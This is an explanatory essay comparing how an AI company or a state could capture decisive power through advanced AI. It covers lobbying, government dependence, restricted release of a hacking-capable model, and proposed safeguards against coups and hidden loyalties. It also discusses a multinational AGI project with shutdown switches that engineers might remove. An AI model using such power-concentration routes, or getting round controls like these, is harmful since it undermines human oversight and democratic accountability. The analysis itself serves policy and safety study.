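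AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants light national regulation in place of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules. Companies also lobby the federal government directly, with Meta spending about $26 million in 2025 and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

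These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's $20 million was less than three hours' revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Campaigns in the 2024 federal elections cost about $15 billion in total, so a company with annual profits of $1 trillion could match that spending with 1.5 per cent of them.

Money does not reliably win elections, however. In 2024 a campaign group funded by cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. But Donald Trump won the state by 11 percentage points, so Brown might have lost anyway. AI companies also disagree about regulation, so their donations partly cancel out. Their donations would have more influence if one company eliminated its rivals, or if all of them agreed on a policy that voters cared little about.

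A company could also influence voters through its products. Davidson said that Elon Musk was already changing the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make it promote political views he liked. Users noticed those changes. They might miss subtler ones, although people who used several companies' chatbots could compare the answers.

A government's dependence on a company could give that company more lasting influence than donations would. Suppose a government uses one company's AI to process taxes, pay pensions and plan military operations. If switching suppliers would take two years and interrupt pensions, ministers might accept higher prices or abandon a law that the company disliked. The company would have little leverage if the government could switch in a week.

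Singh and Reuel illustrate economic dependence with Singapore, where technology companies contributed 17.7 per cent of output in 2024. That figure covers a whole industry, so no single company could threaten to withdraw all of it. A small country that relied on one foreign AI developer would be much more exposed than the United States, which can support several developers and has legal power over most of the leading ones.

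Political influence is the most plausible way for a company to keep a large lead, because it is mostly legal and doesn't require secrecy or force. It is also easier to reverse, since a new government can cancel a contract, repeal a tax break or bring back a regulator. A company that secured ten years of friendly treatment would have a permanent lead only if the government could no longer do these things by the end of that period.

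### A model kept from the public

Exclusive access became a practical issue in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Members could use Mythos to repair their systems before attackers had anything as good.

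Forethought had recommended much the same policy a year earlier. It wanted developers to give powerful hacking AI first to the people who protect critical systems, and it wanted several organisations to monitor how those people used it. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have helped criminals, but keeping it inside Anthropic would have left everyone else undefended.

Anthropic chose which organisations could defend themselves. Hospitals, foreign governments and competitors outside the group had to wait. The group included Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. They were reasonable choices because so many organisations rely on their cloud services, but no public body had to approve them. A less responsible company could use the same power to reward its allies or put pressure on a government.

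Anthropic's access to Mythos was not fully exclusive, because the National Security Agency reportedly had it too. Its advantage was probably also temporary, since Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. This short lag makes it harder for one company to dominate, but easier for small groups to attack important systems. Defenders therefore need to repair those systems before open-weight models catch up.

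Mythos does not bring a company close to being able to stage a coup. Forethought noted in 2025 that armed forces did not yet use enough autonomous weapons for hacking alone to give anyone control of a country. It is more worrying that the public depended on Anthropic to announce Mythos, because a company with worse intentions could keep a stronger model secret. Government testing of new models before release is voluntary.

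### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to stop anyone from using advanced AI to seize power alone. Developers should train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around security. Independent auditors should examine the models, their training data and their training code. Security measures should apply to senior executives as well as junior staff, because executives are most able to demand special access.

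Governments should buy military AI from several developers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Companies should tell employees, auditors, officials and lawmakers from all major parties what their best systems can do. A leader could try to remove these protections, but Forethought argues that they would still help, because many people would seize power only if doing so were easy.

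Several of these measures would slow companies down or expose their secrets, so competition gives each company a reason to avoid them. Forethought therefore wants governments to require them through contracts and laws. It also advises against combining the leading companies into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because there would be no comparable project to check its work. This is a serious objection to the one-company version of Bostrom's proposal. Davidson thought a very well designed single project might be safer than the current situation, where companies face few constraints, but that several regulated companies would be safer still.

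Training AI to obey the law raises problems of its own. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and that the law is often unclear. If California declared independence, an automated army would have to support one side or refuse to act, and its developers would have influenced that decision years earlier. Davidson agreed that strict obedience to today's laws might make countries too rigid. He suggested that AI could follow its best prediction of what reasonable judges would decide, which would be more flexible but give the AI more discretion.

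Checks on companies can also strengthen the government, and a president might misuse AI too. Forethought wants developers' contracts to restrict what governments can do with their models, since a government cannot rewrite a contract alone. This protection can be weak. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Claude's restrictions helped persuade the appeals court to let the Pentagon call the company a supply-chain risk. A company that trained its AI to refuse to take part in a coup might face the same accusation, because the AI could also refuse orders that the Pentagon considers lawful. Congress could remove this risk by requiring such refusals in all military AI, so that neither a president nor a supplier could lawfully disable them.

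## How capture by a company differs from capture by a state

Either a company or a government could end up in control of the same AI, but a company starts with contracts and property, which are worth something only while courts enforce them, and a government starts with taxation and force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how AI could also strengthen them differently. A company with more users collects more data, which it uses to build better models and attract still more users, while a state gains from surveillance and from automating its own offices.

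| | Capture by a company | Capture by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Property, contracts and command of the AI | Law, taxation and force, plus command of the AI |
| Who benefits | Controllers and shareholders, including foreign ones | Rulers, and citizens if the rulers share the gains |
| Who can remove the leaders | Directors, trustees or whoever has most of the votes | Voters and lawmakers in a democracy; other insiders in a dictatorship |
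| Acting as one | Easier, with a single management | Harder, with rival ministries and competing firms |
| Stopping technology from spreading | Can refuse to sell its own | Can also stop other people from selling, copying or stealing it |
| What makes the position last | Courts and a friendly government, or escape from both | Control of the army, and no foreign state strong enough to object |

### Refusing to sell and stopping others from selling

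Davidson argued in his essay for Forethought that a company would find it easier than a country to turn down trades that helped its rivals. Suppose five American companies can each sell a robot design to a German manufacturer for $10 billion. Each sale helps foreigners catch up, which costs the five companies $40 billion in later profits, or $8 billion each. A company that sells is $2 billion better off, so all five sell. Each then earns $10 billion but loses $40 billion across the five sales. If a single company owned all five businesses, it would refuse to sell, because each sale would earn it $10 billion and cost it $40 billion.

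The US government could ban the sales, but it would have to write the rules, inspect shipments and resist five companies' lobbyists. Davidson thought many Americans would also dislike the policy, because it would make them poorer and cut off friendly democracies. He thought a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy would be more likely to manage such a ban. So would the United States and its allies acting together. They already produce more than half of the world's output and could extend their existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

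But a company that refuses to sell can still lose its lead, because its staff can leave with what they know. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A state can imprison someone who takes secrets abroad, and it can put pressure on other governments. At American urging, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, which no AI company could have arranged by itself.

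Davidson also worried that a group that had outgrown everyone else could then split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might not join the first bloc. He thought a single country could ignore the danger, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. A company has much less power over its own parts. If half of its researchers resign, it can enforce their contracts but cannot make them work. A company that used AI to do its research would not have this weakness.

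The most important difference is that a company needs a state's police and courts to protect its property, while a state does not need a company's permission to act. If the police occupy a company's data centre, for example, the company can only sue. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore ranks a private company as the least likely of three candidates to become a world government in practice, behind a single government and a group of governments. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to.

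A state with a decisive lead would have no government above it, but foreign countries might threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared its AI. A company would face those threats as well as threats from its own government. Good internal coordination might let the company move faster than officials for a few months, which is an advantage during an intelligence explosion, but that speed would not make up for lacking an army.

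### Who answers to whom

Each citizen has one vote regardless of wealth, while shareholders have one vote per ordinary share. Foreigners get little power either way, because they have no vote in a national project and the shares they can buy in the leading companies would rarely let them change who is in charge. Bostrom's Gini coefficients, which made shares look slightly fairer than a national project, are a better guide to the distribution of money than of power.

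*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares the constitutional limits on states with the fiduciary duties that company law imposes on directors. These also protect different people. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so someone who owns no shares can sue a company for harming her, but not because its directors failed to put her interests first. A constitution at least gives her rights against her own government.

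Forethought objects to private control partly because nobody designed corporate governance for political power. If a company trained its AI to obey the chief executive, he would be close to a dictator. If it trained the AI to follow the company's own rules, he might still outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders, a small part of society, would have the final say. Forethought also says that nobody has tested corporate governance in this role. This overlooks the East India Company, whose shareholders elected the directors responsible for ruling Bengal, although that experience hardly strengthens the case for companies.

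American voters replaced the president's party in 2016, 2020 and 2024, whereas Meta's outside shareholders have never been able to replace Mark Zuckerberg. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out, however, that countries with free and fair elections also have great inequalities of power and wealth, and concludes that "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question". This is a good reason to doubt that voters would get an equal share of the profits from AI, but it matters less for whether anyone can remove the people in charge.

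Elections are much less certain to keep this power after AGI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments paid for schools and extended the vote partly to get skilled workers and willing recruits. If AI took over all this work, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws, explain them and carry them out. Police with much better surveillance could also stop a protest before it began.

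In 2024 the US government got about 84 per cent of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and about 11 per cent from taxes on company profits. If AI did most of the work, these proportions might roughly reverse. The government would then depend on a few companies for revenue, while citizens might depend on government payments. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that paying people from the profits of AI could make this worse, because the state would gain power over citizens just when it stopped needing their taxes.

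The closest precedents are states that depend on oil revenue. Many of them are less responsive to their people, who pay little tax and have less to bargain with. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one, so established institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still needed its people to run the oil industry, the hospitals and the army. Its success is only modest evidence that institutions would survive in a country where AI could do that work.

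State control is probably safer than private control at first if the state is a democracy, because voters could still get limits written into law before AI made voters dispensable. If those limits failed, the result might be worse than private control, because the rulers would already command the police and the army, which a company's leaders would still have to win over or replace. In a dictatorship, state control doesn't have this initial advantage.

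### Making the position permanent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leading countries or companies could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody yet exploits, such as the solar energy in Davidson's scenario.

A state is better placed than a company to claim resources in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim territory in space, and each must authorise and supervise what its companies do there. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the materials they extract, but they still need the government's permission to launch. A company that wanted to fill the solar system with solar panels would have to keep its government's support throughout, or become strong enough to do without it. A government that broke the treaty would have to worry only about other governments.

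### One project, several companies or a group of governments

How concentrated power becomes also depends on the number of projects. A single government-backed project would be easier to protect from spies and would have more right to make political decisions than a private company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out most of the largest training runs. Chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips first, and private developers could join it, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. By the paper's own estimate, this would reduce the number of leading projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

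A single project might also have more time to test its AI. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China, and pooling their chips would increase the lead to nine months. The project could then spend three more months on testing and still be six months ahead. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that China might respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal the model. American leaders might also find it politically difficult to pause a project they had justified as a way to beat China.

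The main danger of a single project is that it would have no rivals able and eager to expose its misconduct. Competing companies also have to sell their best AI to keep their customers, which gives everyone else some of its power. A single project could keep its best system to itself, and would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. The government could design safeguards, such as letting many firms compete to sell access to the project's models and banning the project from political lobbying. But the project's leaders could abandon these safeguards once they were strong enough.

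For this reason Forethought judged in 2024 that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, although it was very unsure. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately covers only the worries about a single project, concedes that many separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Several companies also prevent concentration only while they stay close in capability. If one pulled far ahead, the world would have a single project after all, without any of the safeguards a government might have designed for one.

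Several governments could instead share control. In January 2026 Forethought tentatively favoured this option, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier warning about putting all AGI development in one place. The newer proposal would allow a near-monopoly on AGI to gain more time to deal with its dangers, and the member countries would be relied on to restrain one another. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, and its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and ban other frontier training runs on their territory.

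The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, but companies and individuals would get none. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

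The first condition, a two-thirds majority, is weaker than it looks. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, or almost everything the other founders had. But if private investors bought the whole 23 per cent as non-voting shares, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is slightly more than two-thirds. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it. That rule is much stronger, because any four founders could block a decision, even if they owned very little.

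Intelsat worked much as its designers hoped. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The governments signed an interim agreement in 1964, just two years after Congress committed the country to the project, and promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent.

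The United States gave up its majority when it still needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, and wanted to win friends during the Cold War. An American government with a decisive lead in AI might need nothing comparable from its partners, and could refuse to renegotiate. Forethought's proposal is meant to prevent this by placing half of the computing power outside the United States, giving every founder's leaders a switch that shuts the data centres down, and splitting the encrypted model so that six founders must agree to unlock it. American engineers might remove the switches, a weakness they share with those in Bostrom's plan.

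A group of democracies would still leave out most of the world. Forethought replies that the largest gain comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. On this scale, though, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten counts for as much as extending representation from 800 million people to everyone alive. People outside the group would reasonably disagree. A better argument for a limited group is that the United States might refuse to join a project in which every country had an equal say, and build AGI by itself.

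### When a company and a state share the lead

Singh and Reuel point out that companies and states can strengthen and weaken each other at the same time, so a lead may not end up clearly with either. A company that helped the police with surveillance while fighting a special tax could appear to serve the government or to control it, depending on which activity one examined.

In one mixed outcome, a company captures a government and rules through it. Honduras came close to this after Samuel Zemurray, an American banana importer, helped pay for an armed expedition in 1911 that returned a former president, Manuel Bonilla, to power. Bonilla's government then gave Zemurray's business land and tax relief. Honduras kept its president and courts, but a foreign businessman had helped choose who ran it. An AI company might gain similar power over a small country because, as Segal warns, it could cut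 weaker states off from computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

Conversely, a state could rule through a company that remains private on paper. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a government could get most of what nationalisation offers by monopolising the computing power needed for frontier AI. Companies would keep their shareholders, offices and brands, but they could train a leading model only if the government let them use its chips. Their shares might still do well, because investors would profit from work the state directed.

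China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, which moves civilian technology such as AI quickly into the armed forces, shows how a state can direct private companies without owning them. In 2017 President Xi Jinping took charge of a new commission to run the policy. Segal writes that the companies' interests do not always match the state's, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command, setting the long-term strategy and steering private business towards it. He considers the stability of this relationship one of China's advantages over the United States.

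The Chinese Communist Party's shareholdings in private companies are a poor guide to its power over them. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to name one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, but they know how Jack Ma lost control of Ant and so have reason not to defy the Party. Fusion is therefore closer to a state ruling through private companies than to an equal partnership. A founder who expects to lose control if he becomes too powerful also has less reason to build a leading company in China, a drawback that Segal's account of the arrangement's stability leaves out.

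An alliance is different because each side can refuse the other. COMSAT, the company that managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, was an early American attempt at one. Congress created it in 1962, partly to keep AT&T from monopolising satellite communications. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed only three of its 15 directors, but the company needed the government for launches and diplomacy. The government got a worldwide network without having to own it.

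These outcomes differ in whether the company or the state can overrule the other when they disagree. Suppose a government orders a company to stop training a model, and the company believes this will cost it $500 billion. If the company stops, and its directors could expect to lose their jobs for refusing, the state is in charge. If the training continues and the minister who gave the order loses his job, the company is in charge. If they settle on a shorter pause because each could badly hurt the other, they have an alliance. By this standard, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had captured the other in their dispute, because the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted and Anthropic could not keep the Pentagon's business.

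When a company and a government agree for a long time, it is harder to tell which one is in control. The company may do what the government wants without being ordered to, or officials may drop a law before proposing it because they know the company will object. It helps to look for decisions that seriously harmed one side's interests, and to check which side has the practical means to win a dispute, such as the power to dismiss the other's leaders, a working copy of the model, or the ability to turn off the data centres.

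Forethought expects that if a private company were about to build AGI first, its government would probably take charge, hastily and without involving other countries. An attempt at private capture could then end with a state in control, perhaps with the company's founders as advisers and its shareholders still receiving dividends.

In a democracy, the next change of government is a useful test of whether a company has more power than ministers or only had influence over the previous ones. It has more power if the new ministers need its consent to withdraw the favours it received.
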